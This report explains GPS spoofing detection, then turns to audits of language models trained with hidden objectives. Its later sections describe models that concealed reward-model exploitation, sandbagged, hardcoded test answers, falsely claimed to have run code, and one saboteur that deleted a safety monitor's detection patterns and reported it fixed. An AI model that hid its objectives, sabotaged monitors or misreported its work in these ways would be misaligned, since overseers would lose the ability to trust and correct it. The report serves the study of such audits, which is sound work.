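Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any detector using GPS and a ship's usual instruments could reliably catch a subtle attack in time. They calculated the risk of missing one only for their own detector, so their doubt about other detectors is a judgement. A better model of local currents would improve detection, as would accepting more false alarms. Other detectors add up small discrepancies over time or examine the signals themselves.

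### Faults and fraud

Bhatti and Humphreys argue that a ship's backup systems are designed for obvious failures and are likely to fail against a deliberate attacker: "outlaws are different from outliers; fraud is different from faults". This difference affects their calculations.

The integrity risk calculation for satellite receivers uses a known, low fault rate. Bhatti and Humphreys had no comparable rate for attacks, so they assumed that an attack was certain. Their figure of 90 per cent is therefore the risk once an attack is under way. It can't be compared directly with aviation's limits on integrity risk, which take account of how rare faults are.

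An attacker can also adapt to the detector. If engineers knew exactly how the false position would move, they could design a much more sensitive test for that path, but an attacker who learned of the test could choose a different path. The researchers looked for a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone, but they didn't find one, and whether one exists is an open question. They settled for a test that requires no assumptions about the false path and responds to any departure from the ship's expected motion.

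Records of ordinary voyages show how currents behave but not what an attacker will do. Conformal prediction has a similar limit when a language model may have a hidden objective.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A fault led to the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995, although almost every check that could have exposed it was available. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard, its GPS antenna cable came loose and the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning. The unit no longer allowed for wind and current, which pushed the ship west. When it ran aground near Nantucket the next evening, it was 31 kilometres off its track. Its average drift was about 0.25 metres per second, half the rate in the first stage of the yacht experiment.

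The GPS unit gave a one-second warning chirp and then displayed "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them during their watches. The unit also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the NTSB found that the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that marking.

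The officers relied instead on a louder alarm, which would sound if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position by more than 200 metres. With the cable loose, both positions came from the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm never sounded during the voyage. The officers also plotted positions by hand every hour, but this was no better as a check because they copied the coordinates from the GPS unit.

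The ship also had a working receiver for Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, and it showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with GPS twice that afternoon and found a difference of about a mile, but the NTSB concluded that the crew had not been deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed, and as far as he knew it had not failed. The depth alarm could have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero.

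As the ship approached land, the officers interpreted what they saw to fit the display. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he accepted it as the buoy because GPS showed the ship on track. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west.

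During the next watch, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged both reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The master visited the bridge twice, but he relied on his officers' reports and the same map display. A few minutes after his second visit, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again did nothing.

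The NTSB said the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". The system had worked well for more than three years, and its detailed map looked more convincing than a missing buoy or an unexpected light. No one was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

After the Royal Majesty accident, manufacturers made the loss of GPS signals more obvious on the bridge, and spare GPS units became standard. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that neither change protects against spoofing. The receiver never appears to lose its signal, the spare unit reports the same false position, and dead reckoning can still seem to agree with it. The Royal Majesty's second officer could have found the correct position on the Loran-C receiver if he had taken the missing buoy seriously, but a suspicious crew on the yacht would have had much less evidence to check.

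### Spoofing in aviation and shipping

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote their paper, they knew of no confirmed malicious attacks of this kind. Spoofing is now common near conflict zones. *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025) analysed the positions that aircraft broadcast during 2024. From about May, spoofing affected 1,000 to 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Black Sea and the Middle East. The number fell below 500 a day from about September, largely because spoofing declined in those two busy areas.

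Most airliners detect the false position and navigate by other means, so large deviations from course have been very rare. But spoofing can trigger false warnings that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, and crews who often hear them may stop trusting the real ones. Some equipment doesn't recover until it is restarted. Of 397 transatlantic flights spoofed over the Black Sea in the summer of 2024, 10 per cent were still reporting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached the ocean.

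The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported interference hotspots in the Middle East, Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and the Baltic. The Federal Aviation Administration still can't detect spoofing as it happens and investigates only after somebody reports it, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*.

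Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology analysed position broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels. In September 2026 they reported 31 areas of persistent abnormal GPS activity, with strong evidence of wide-area spoofing in at least 22. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025, months after the abnormal activity there began. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) says the grounding has been attributed to spoofing.

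These counts mostly reflect conspicuous spoofing. Felux and colleagues looked for sudden jumps, unrealistic speeds and inconsistent altitudes, and kept only false locations that several aircraft had reported. Their method would not count a single vessel steered slowly off course, as the yacht was.

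## Catching a spoofer that moves slowly

The false drift was hard to detect on the yacht because an ocean current could have caused the same drift. Aircraft have a better check in their accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. These sensors use no radio signals, so a spoofer's transmission cannot alter what they measure. By adding up many small disagreements between the sensors and the satellite signals, a monitor can detect an attack too gradual to stand out in any single measurement.

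### Comparing satellite signals with measured motion

An inertial navigation system starts from a known position and speed. It adds up the measured accelerations to update the speed, then adds up the speed to update the position. A gust that pushes an aircraft sideways also accelerates it, so the system measures the movement, whereas a ship's speed log does not detect drift caused by a current.

The weakness of inertial navigation is drift. An accelerometer with a constant error b causes a position error of about ½bt² after time t. If b is 0.0001 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by 1 metre after 140 seconds and by 18 metres after ten minutes.

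Aircraft often combine satellite and inertial measurements in a Kalman filter. The inertial sensors predict the next satellite measurement, and the filter uses the innovation (the difference between the measurement and the prediction) to correct the position and estimate the sensors' own errors. A spoofing monitor can use the same innovations, so it needs little extra computation. However, false signals also affect the estimates of the sensor errors. If the filter wrongly attributes part of a disagreement to sensor error, later false signals will be closer to its predictions.

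The spoofer also has to reproduce the aircraft's real movements. Suppose false signals make an aircraft appear 10 metres too high. The autopilot lowers the aircraft to correct this, and the accelerometers measure the descent. The false signals must include that descent, and the aircraft's response to each gust, or they won't match the sensor readings. The spoofer therefore needs to know the aircraft's position at every moment.

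### A Boeing 747 on final approach

Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017), in *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, calculated how well such a monitor would protect a Boeing 747 on final approach. Their monitor scales and squares each innovation, as the yacht's detector did, but keeps a running total:

q = Σ (innovation ÷ expected standard deviation)²

The full formula for several satellites also accounts for correlations between their innovations. The monitor raises an alarm when q exceeds a threshold, which the team chose to give a false alarm probability of one in a million.

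The researchers assumed that every satellite measurement was false and that the spoofer knew the error characteristics of the aircraft's equipment. They calculated the sequence of false signals that would cause the largest altitude error relative to the evidence it would leave in q. This ratio is the same as the slope in RAIM, but it covers a sequence of measurements instead of a single moment.

The team measured performance by the integrity risk, which here is the probability that the altitude error exceeds 10 metres without an alarm. For a given sequence of false signals, the error in the filter's latest estimate is statistically independent of the innovations, so the risk is a simple product:

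integrity risk = P(altitude error above 10 m) × P(no alarm)

If the spoofer tracked the aircraft perfectly, the risk depended on how long the attack lasted. With two satellite updates a second, the risk was below one in 10 million for attacks shorter than 135 seconds, but about six in a million for an attack of 140 seconds. It kept rising for longer attacks because the false signals had more time to corrupt the filter's estimates of the sensor errors.

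The risk stayed below one in a billion if the spoofer's estimate of the aircraft's altitude had a typical error of more than 4 millimetres. Such a small error matters because the monitor adds up its effects over hundreds of measurements, and because it is twice the receiver noise that the team assumed in the most precise satellite measurements. The researchers think no existing combination of lasers, radar and cameras could realistically track an aircraft that accurately.

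These figures, like the 90 per cent risk for the yacht's detector, assume that an attack is certain. The aircraft's monitor does far better because it has much better information about the vehicle's real motion and because the spoofer is uncertain about that motion.

However, the aircraft result comes from a simulation with high-quality sensors. The team assumed that each tracking error was independent of the one before, and averaged over only 20 samples of these errors to limit computing time, which is a small sample for estimating a risk of one in a billion. In the main calculations, the team also assumed that the monitor starts its total when the attack begins. Attacks that began later were less dangerous in further simulations, but the team left earlier attacks for future work.

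### Adding up weak evidence

Members of the same group later designed a monitor to detect the spoofer's tracking errors. It uses only the part of each innovation that a position error would produce, which excludes much of the unrelated noise. Tracking errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they increase the variance of the discrepancy without changing its average, and the monitor tests for that increase.

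Suppose the monitor squares N independent discrepancies, after dividing each by its normal standard deviation, and adds them up. Under normal conditions, the total has a mean of N and a standard deviation of √(2N). If the variance is higher by a fraction δ, the mean rises to N(1 + δ). The gap between the two means, measured in normal standard deviations, is

δN ÷ √(2N) = δ√(N/2)

The table shows the gap when the discrepancies have 10 per cent more variance than normal.

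| Measurements | Time at two per second | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 1 |
| 800 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 2 |
| 5,000 | 42 minutes | 5 |
| 20,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 10 |

Individual measurements would be almost no help in detecting the spoofer, because discrepancies of more than two standard deviations would occur 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent normally.

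Even a gap of 5 is not enough for a reliable alarm. A false alarm rate of one in 100,000 puts the threshold about 4.3 standard deviations above normal, so after 5,000 measurements the monitor would still miss more than a quarter of attacks. After 20,000, it would miss about one in 10 million.

Real tracking errors would probably be much easier to detect. The group simulated an aircraft cruising at 40,000 feet with two satellite updates a second and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. When the spoofer's tracking error was 10 centimetres, the probability of missing the attack became negligible in less than a minute. Errors that changed slowly, staying correlated over about 40 seconds, took longer to detect but still less than a minute. Car-grade inertial sensors performed almost as well as those made for aircraft navigation, because the method depends mainly on low noise over short periods.

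Accumulating measurements works only if engineers know the normal variance accurately. If they underestimated it by about 10 per cent, the total after 5,000 measurements would show roughly the same gap even with no spoofer present. That is an error of only about 5 per cent in the standard deviation, so a monitor that accumulates more measurements also needs a more accurate model of normal conditions.

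The same arithmetic applies to a language model whose bias shows only in the proportions of its outputs. If an unbiased model would put chocolate in 20 per cent of its dessert recipes and a biased one puts it in 22 per cent, the gap is 1 standard deviation after 400 recipes and 5 after 10,000. But someone would first have to establish that the unbiased rate was 20 per cent. A hidden objective may also leave nothing like a spoofer's tracking error, because it is part of the model itself.

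### When to start counting, and how to recover

The crew doesn't know when an attack will begin, and starting the total too early dilutes the evidence. If 5,000 normal measurements came before 200 with 10 per cent more variance, the total would exceed its normal expected value by only about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 1 for the 200 alone. Frequently restarting the total avoids this but discards evidence of a slow attack.

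By the time the alarm sounds, false signals may have corrupted the filter's estimates of position and sensor errors. Switching off the satellite input at that point would leave the aircraft navigating from a false starting position.

The group proposes running several overlapping checks. At the start of each one, the computer saves the current position and then updates a copy using only the inertial sensors. It compares this copy with the position that also uses satellites, which is a form of solution separation that leaves out all the satellites at once. This comparison detects sudden attacks quickly, while the accumulated total detects slow ones. If an alarm sounds, the computer can go back to the result of an earlier check that finished without an alarm and continue from there on inertial sensors alone.

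The comparison also provides a protection level against spoofing:

PL = k₁σₛ + k₂σᵢ

Here σₛ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two positions, and σᵢ is that of the inertial-only position. The multipliers k₁ and k₂ depend on the permitted rates of false alarms and missed attacks. The protection level grows during each check because the inertial position drifts. The accumulated total can't provide a protection level in flight, so engineers must establish its performance beforehand by simulating many satellite positions and tracking errors.

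A monitor from the aerospace company Honeywell shows how much performance can depend on equipment and test conditions. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) describes simulated tests of the monitor at 380 locations, using the error characteristics of one of Honeywell's small inertial units.

| Type of false path | Size of the false offset | Result |
|---|---|---|
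| Sudden change in position | 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) or more | Met the 99% requirement |
| Sudden change in speed | About 50 m/s | Met the 99% requirement |
| Steady acceleration away from the true path | Various | 93% success in the worst case |

Honeywell's monitor performed worst against the most gradual type of attack, and it reliably detected only offsets far larger than the 10-metre limit in the 747 study. It used less precise satellite measurements, and the test added the false offset to the aircraft's true path, so there were no tracking errors to detect. The 747 result therefore does not show how well equipment already in service would perform.

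In the tests where the monitor succeeded, the system navigated using its inertial sensors during the attack and returned to GPS afterwards. In a long attack, the inertial position drifts too far to use, but the monitor can still check for spoofing.

### Power, distortion and direction

Other detectors examine the radio signal itself. To measure a satellite's distance, a receiver compares the incoming signal with a stored copy of that satellite's code, shifting the copy in time until the two match. The strength of the match, plotted against the time shift, forms a peak. A false signal that arrives at nearly the same time as the real one usually distorts this peak, and it adds to the total power the receiver picks up.

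*GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (Wesson, Gross and colleagues, 2017) combines a power check with a distortion check because neither is reliable alone. A power check can miss a weak false signal, and it can't distinguish spoofing from the small illegal jammers that some drivers carry. A distortion check can miss a strong false signal, because the receiver automatically turns down its amplification and the real signal disappears into the noise. With both checks running, a spoofer who can't block the real signals is likely to trigger one or the other, because a weak false signal should distort the peak and a strong one should raise the power.

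The combined detector classifies a signal as normal, reflected, spoofed or jammed. Wesson and colleagues based these categories on the physics of radio signals and on recordings, because a detector fitted only to past attacks might miss a new kind of attack. In more than 900,000 tests on over 25 sets of recordings, the combined detector raised an alarm for every spoofing or jamming attack. Its false alarm rate was below 0.6 per cent for each satellite signal. That is low for a signal check, but 0.6 per cent is 90 times the rate of 1 in 15,000 commonly used for RAIM.

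The method also needs a fairly clear view of the satellites. In a city, a building can block the direct signal, so that a reflection reaches the receiver more strongly than the direct signal does. Wesson and colleagues say a receiver can't reliably distinguish this from weak spoofing. Their detector is also designed to work while false signals are taking over from real ones, because the two have to interact to cause distortion. An inertial monitor can keep collecting evidence after the takeover.

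The direction of incoming signals can also help reveal a spoofer. Real signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while a single transmitter sends all its false signals from one place. A receiver with several antennas or a moving antenna can measure the difference. The extra hardware adds size and cost, which makes the method more practical for aircraft than for phones.

### What a digital signature proves

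Europe's Galileo satellites give receivers a cryptographic way to check where a navigation message came from. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025. It was the first of its kind for civilian users, according to the European Commission's *Observer* (2025).

*Experimental Assessment of OSNMA-Enabled GNSS Positioning in Interference-Affected RF Environments* (Rusu-Casandra and Lohan, 2025) explains how OSNMA works. A satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data with a tag, a short code calculated from the data and a secret key. It broadcasts the key only later, and the receiver then uses it to recalculate the tag. If the two tags match, the receiver accepts the data.

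The receiver must also check that the key is genuine. Galileo creates a chain of keys by repeatedly applying a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse, and releases the keys in the opposite order. Applying the function to a new key gives the one released before it, so a receiver can check each key against an earlier one, but nobody can work out the next key in advance. A digital signature confirms the key at the start of the chain.

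Once a key is public, anyone can use it to calculate a valid tag, so the receiver must reject data that arrives too late. The European Commission therefore says a receiver must already know Galileo's time to within a certain accuracy.

OSNMA authenticates the contents of the message, but a receiver also needs to measure how long the signal took to arrive, so a genuine message with a false arrival time can still produce a false position. Rusu-Casandra and Lohan say that OSNMA makes the timing harder to fake but can't fully confirm a position on its own.

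A second service will address this by encrypting the signal that receivers use to measure distance. On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to find their positions. The Norwegian test took place during an annual event where the authorities broadcast jamming and spoofing signals, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). The service is due for validation in 2027 before it becomes operational. In earlier field tests in Norway, ESA found that receivers with OSNMA could distinguish genuine navigation messages from altered ones.

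OSNMA is already in commercial use. Since December 2025, the European Union has required all newly registered trucks and buses to record driving times with a tachograph that supports it. The Galileo programme also plans to authenticate the data that GPS satellites broadcast, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

Authentication doesn't make a receiver immune to spoofing. Tabatabaei and Keshmiri Esfandabadi report in *The INDALOS Approach* that their company deceived a modern OSNMA-equipped receiver in a laboratory. The company sells a competing monitoring system and gave few details, so the result shows such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

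A signature also can't show that a message is true. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* reports that a GPS satellite had an error of 448 metres in June 2012, and that a Galileo satellite's orbit and clock data led to a distance error of 540 metres in September 2021. Authentication would have confirmed that the data came from the right satellite, but the data would still have been wrong. RAIM is better suited to these faults, because no other satellite in the same constellation was faulty at the time. Similarly, proof that an answer came unaltered from a particular language model would not show that the answer is correct.

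The correction messages that services such as EGNOS broadcast are another weak point because they do not yet have cryptographic protection. According to an Inside GNSS article, that protection is expected to take several more years. False corrections can shift the calculated position without changing the apparent speed or acceleration, so comparing motion alone would not reveal them. Until the messages are protected, receivers could reject implausibly large corrections. For the older single-frequency service, this would reduce the largest position error in the article's analysis from 32 kilometres to between 300 and 1,500 metres, but it would not cover some kinds of false correction.

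### False alarms in practice

A failed authentication check doesn't prove that someone is spoofing. Researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded satellite signals in eastern Estonia during real jamming, which drowns out signals instead of imitating them. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports that OSNMA checks failed for some satellites because jamming made the authentication data harder to read, even though there was no spoofing and the receiver never completely lost the signals.

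Ordinary surroundings can cause false alarms too. Tabatabaei and Keshmiri Esfandabadi describe a receiver that reported spoofing because its antenna was near a window, where reflections distorted the signal.

False signals are sometimes accidental. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, somebody failed to shut down a satellite signal simulator properly, and phones within about 10 metres began to show the wrong date or time. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026) include the incident in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, their survey of ways to protect phones. They note that many published detectors need raw signal data that phones don't make available.

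Receiver designers also have to decide whether to use a satellite whose authentication status is unknown. Rusu-Casandra and Lohan tested a commercial receiver with two settings. The "strict" setting uses only Galileo satellites that have passed the authentication check, while the "loose" one rejects only satellites that have failed it and uses the rest, including GPS.

The strict setting gives more assurance but leaves fewer satellites for calculating a position. An earlier study that Rusu-Casandra and Lohan cite found that a stationary receiver in southern Finland with a clear view of the sky could get an authenticated position 99.74 per cent of the time. On a drive of about 400 km in the same region, other researchers found that the strict setting made positions less accurate and less often available, even on open roads.

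## Audits of models trained to hide an objective

Engineers can measure how well a spoofing detector works because they choose the false signals. An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives. Researchers test these audits similarly, by training an objective into a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Auditors have found many of these objectives, but their success depends heavily on what they can examine and how the researchers trained the model.

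### Four teams and one model

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an auditing game based on their model that added chocolate to recipes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing that its objective was to exploit flaws in reward models. Three teams had the model's weights (the network's adjustable values) and samples of its training data. The fourth could only send the model text and read its replies. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

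Some of the evidence came from the model's behaviour. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation, but an auditor with enough control can make it write the user's next message instead. Marks told VentureBeat that the model had learned to conceal its objective only when writing as the assistant, so it sometimes revealed the objective when imitating a user.

The training data was more direct evidence, because it included the invented documents about reward models. Auditors could find relevant passages by searching the data by meaning or by using the model's internal values. According to United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, the internal values sometimes led to the documents when a search by meaning had failed, but in other cases the search did just as well.

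The auditors read the model's internal values with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that works on the same principle as the dictionary learning in the runway study. It breaks down the values for each fragment of text into a few patterns, called features. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it most strongly. In the auditing game, the features connected the model's odd answers with the documents that described the flaws.

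Marks suggested to VentureBeat that developers could give a new model to skilled auditors before release, and that if the auditors found no hidden goal, this would "provide some assurance". The amount of assurance depends on how often such auditors miss a hidden goal. Three successes in three attempts are encouraging, but all three teams studied the same model. Even if the attempts were independent, they would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate was above 37 per cent.

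People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an AI agent to play it repeatedly, using conversation, searches of the training data and the model's internal features. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. The team had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on a new model. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

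### An open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, December 2025). They trained it on the same invented documents, then on pairs of answers, rewarding the answer that exploited more of the flaws. They left five flaws out of this second stage, but the finished model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models as well as particular habits.

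The team then trained the model to hide its objective. An automated questioner tried to make the model admit what it was doing, and the researchers rewarded answers that revealed nothing. Afterwards, the model almost never revealed its objective, even when the questioner had been told what it was.

The methods that had worked in the original game failed in the replication. In the original game, 1.2 per cent of the messages that the model wrote as a user contained information about reward model flaws, as did 11.4 per cent of its continuations of a third-person description of the assistant. In the replication, both rates were almost zero in 100 samples each. This is weak evidence of a difference for the first method, because a rate of 1.2 per cent would produce no revealing messages in 100 samples about 30 per cent of the time. It is much stronger evidence for the second, because a rate of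 11.4 per cent would produce none less than once in 100,000 times.

The researchers still found a clue in the model's internal features. One of the 20 most active responded when the model exploited quite different flaws, such as adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. It also responded to the invented documents. This was a fairer test than that of Marks and colleagues, because they had trained their sparse autoencoder on those documents, while this one came from the original Llama model and had never processed them.

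However, Sheshadri and colleagues knew the objective when they examined the features. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor might not have recognised its significance. The researchers say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which used models that deliberately underperformed on tests, raised a similar doubt. The auditors did not try sparse autoencoders during the game because training them for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later examined two of the models, already knowing whether each was deliberately underperforming. They found a feature that auditors might have taken as evidence of underperformance, but its strength was only weakly related to how much the models underperformed.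 They still disagreed about whether sparse autoencoders would have helped the auditors.

### AuditBench

An audit of one model can't show how audits perform in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The team trained four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of instilling it and two ways of teaching the model to conceal it.

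The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After investigating a model, it made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It could hold ordinary conversations with the model, either with no other tools or with one of 12 extra tools. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each set-up, nearly 12,000 times in all. The table shows some of the results.

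| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | The model continues text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | The model continues an answer whose first words are supplied | 51.6% |
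| Petri | Another auditing agent supplies records of its own conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A program shifts the model's internal values towards those linked with honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools all relied on a helper model to write a wide range of prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques succeeded about 35 per cent of the time, no better than ordinary conversation. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

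Tools that read or changed internal values were less useful overall, but they could help a lot in particular cases. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. On one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to features about regulation and government. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes internal values in ordinary language, and in 15 with prefilling and generated prompts.

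The agent did not always draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. Some models wrote code that passed a set of tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features about the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

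### The effect of training on the audit

The training method strongly affected whether the agent found a behaviour. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. According to the project's announcement, before concealment training the document-trained models revealed their behaviour in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models to about 9 per cent. After the stronger form of concealment training, which used both good and bad examples, Sheshadri and colleagues measured rates of about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

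Models taught from documents remained easier to audit even after this training. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 83 per cent of runs on these models, perhaps because the tool had them continue plain text, the same kind of material they had learned from. Part of the tool's success may therefore come from recovering the training material, which would not help with an objective that no document describes.

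Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2 per cent of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger version. On these harder models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered the agent's success rate.

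Repeating an audit does not necessarily solve this, because repeated runs can miss the same behaviour. If every run had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success, five runs would have an 89 per cent chance of finding the behaviour. But the agent found some behaviours almost always and others almost never. With conversation alone, it discovered in 60 of 64 runs that a model withheld information from users who might harm animals. It had caught the version sceptical of regulation in only one of 16 runs, and at that rate five more runs would have about a 28 per cent chance of success.

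AuditBench also does not measure false alarms the way navigation tests do. Every model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses do not count against the agent if the tenth is right. A developer auditing a new model would not know whether there was anything to find and would have to decide which of the ten guesses to believe.

### Three overt saboteurs

Anthropic tested its own audits on a mix of harmful and benign models. The company uses Claude models to write research code and monitor other AI agents, so a model that sabotaged this work could make the next generation of models less safe. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a blind auditing game with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic.

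To create the saboteurs, the team told a model to sabotage the company's work, recorded what it did, removed the instruction and trained on the records. The team calls the saboteurs overt because it did not train them to evade an audit. In one conversation, a simulated engineer asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

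The audit began with an automated agent holding about 2,100 conversations with each model. The agent then wrote a report on each model and averaged its scores for different kinds of bad behaviour. Only the most blatant saboteur stood out clearly in the reports and averages. Summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged sabotage by the other two models, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of summaries.

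Simple averaging can easily have this effect. Suppose 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3. The overall average is 3.07, which would be hard to distinguish from 3 if other behaviour also varied. A monitor that adds up weak evidence works well against a small bias in every measurement, but it can miss a few extreme cases that a person would recognise at once.

A human auditor solved the problem by reading the highest-scoring conversations, and correctly identified all five models within the two hours allowed. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. When the researchers gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert security flaws into Anthropic's systems, but the auditor did not discover this during the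 game.

Treutlein and colleagues call the investigation preliminary. All three saboteurs sometimes acted so destructively that a single conversation could expose them. They also sabotaged some work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. A more careful saboteur might make its work only slightly worse, in ways that looked like honest mistakes. Auditors would then need to compare its average performance with what it was capable of, which the team had not seen their automated agents do effectively. A model might also behave well whenever it recognised an audit.

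The benign models misbehaved more than the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the saboteurs harder to spot. If the saboteurs had been compared with the production version, the automated scores alone would have exposed all three. Five models are too few to establish a detection rate, since tossing a coin for each would classify all five correctly in one game out of 32 on average.

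### Whether planted objectives are realistic

All of these audits face the objection that planted objectives may differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant an objective by training a finished model intensively on one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces in its internal values. Finding those traces might therefore be weak evidence that an audit would detect a hidden objective that arose in ordinary training.

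Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, in 61 small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but tools that read the models' internal values still found the habits far more easily in some models than in others. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real bias might arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had picked them up by imitating another model's answers. The researchers conclude that there is substantial doubt about using current models with planted habits to judge these tools.

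Planting an objective can also damage a model's general abilities, and *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that this damage may make some auditing tools look worse than they are. The study examined 19 planted models with the logit lens, which translates values from the middle of the network into words. The lens recovered more words related to the planted habit from models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Audits of planted models could therefore be easier or harder than audits of real ones, and no one knows by how much.

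Researchers have begun to test methods on behaviour that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used the idea that a model which already has a behaviour in some situations should need less training to show it in others. They trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour but allowed only a small share of the trainable values to change. They then calculated

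recovered share = (behaviour after limited training) ÷ (behaviour after full training)

The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. The team's ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, although other researchers had used a large search to find prompts that triggered it. When 5 per cent of the trainable values could change, the recovered share was 0.64 for false claims about running code and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the large search had not found in this model.

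The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. An auditor must suspect a behaviour to write the training examples, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A false claim about running code is also a behaviour, and doesn't show that the model has an objective.

### Models that came to side with their grader

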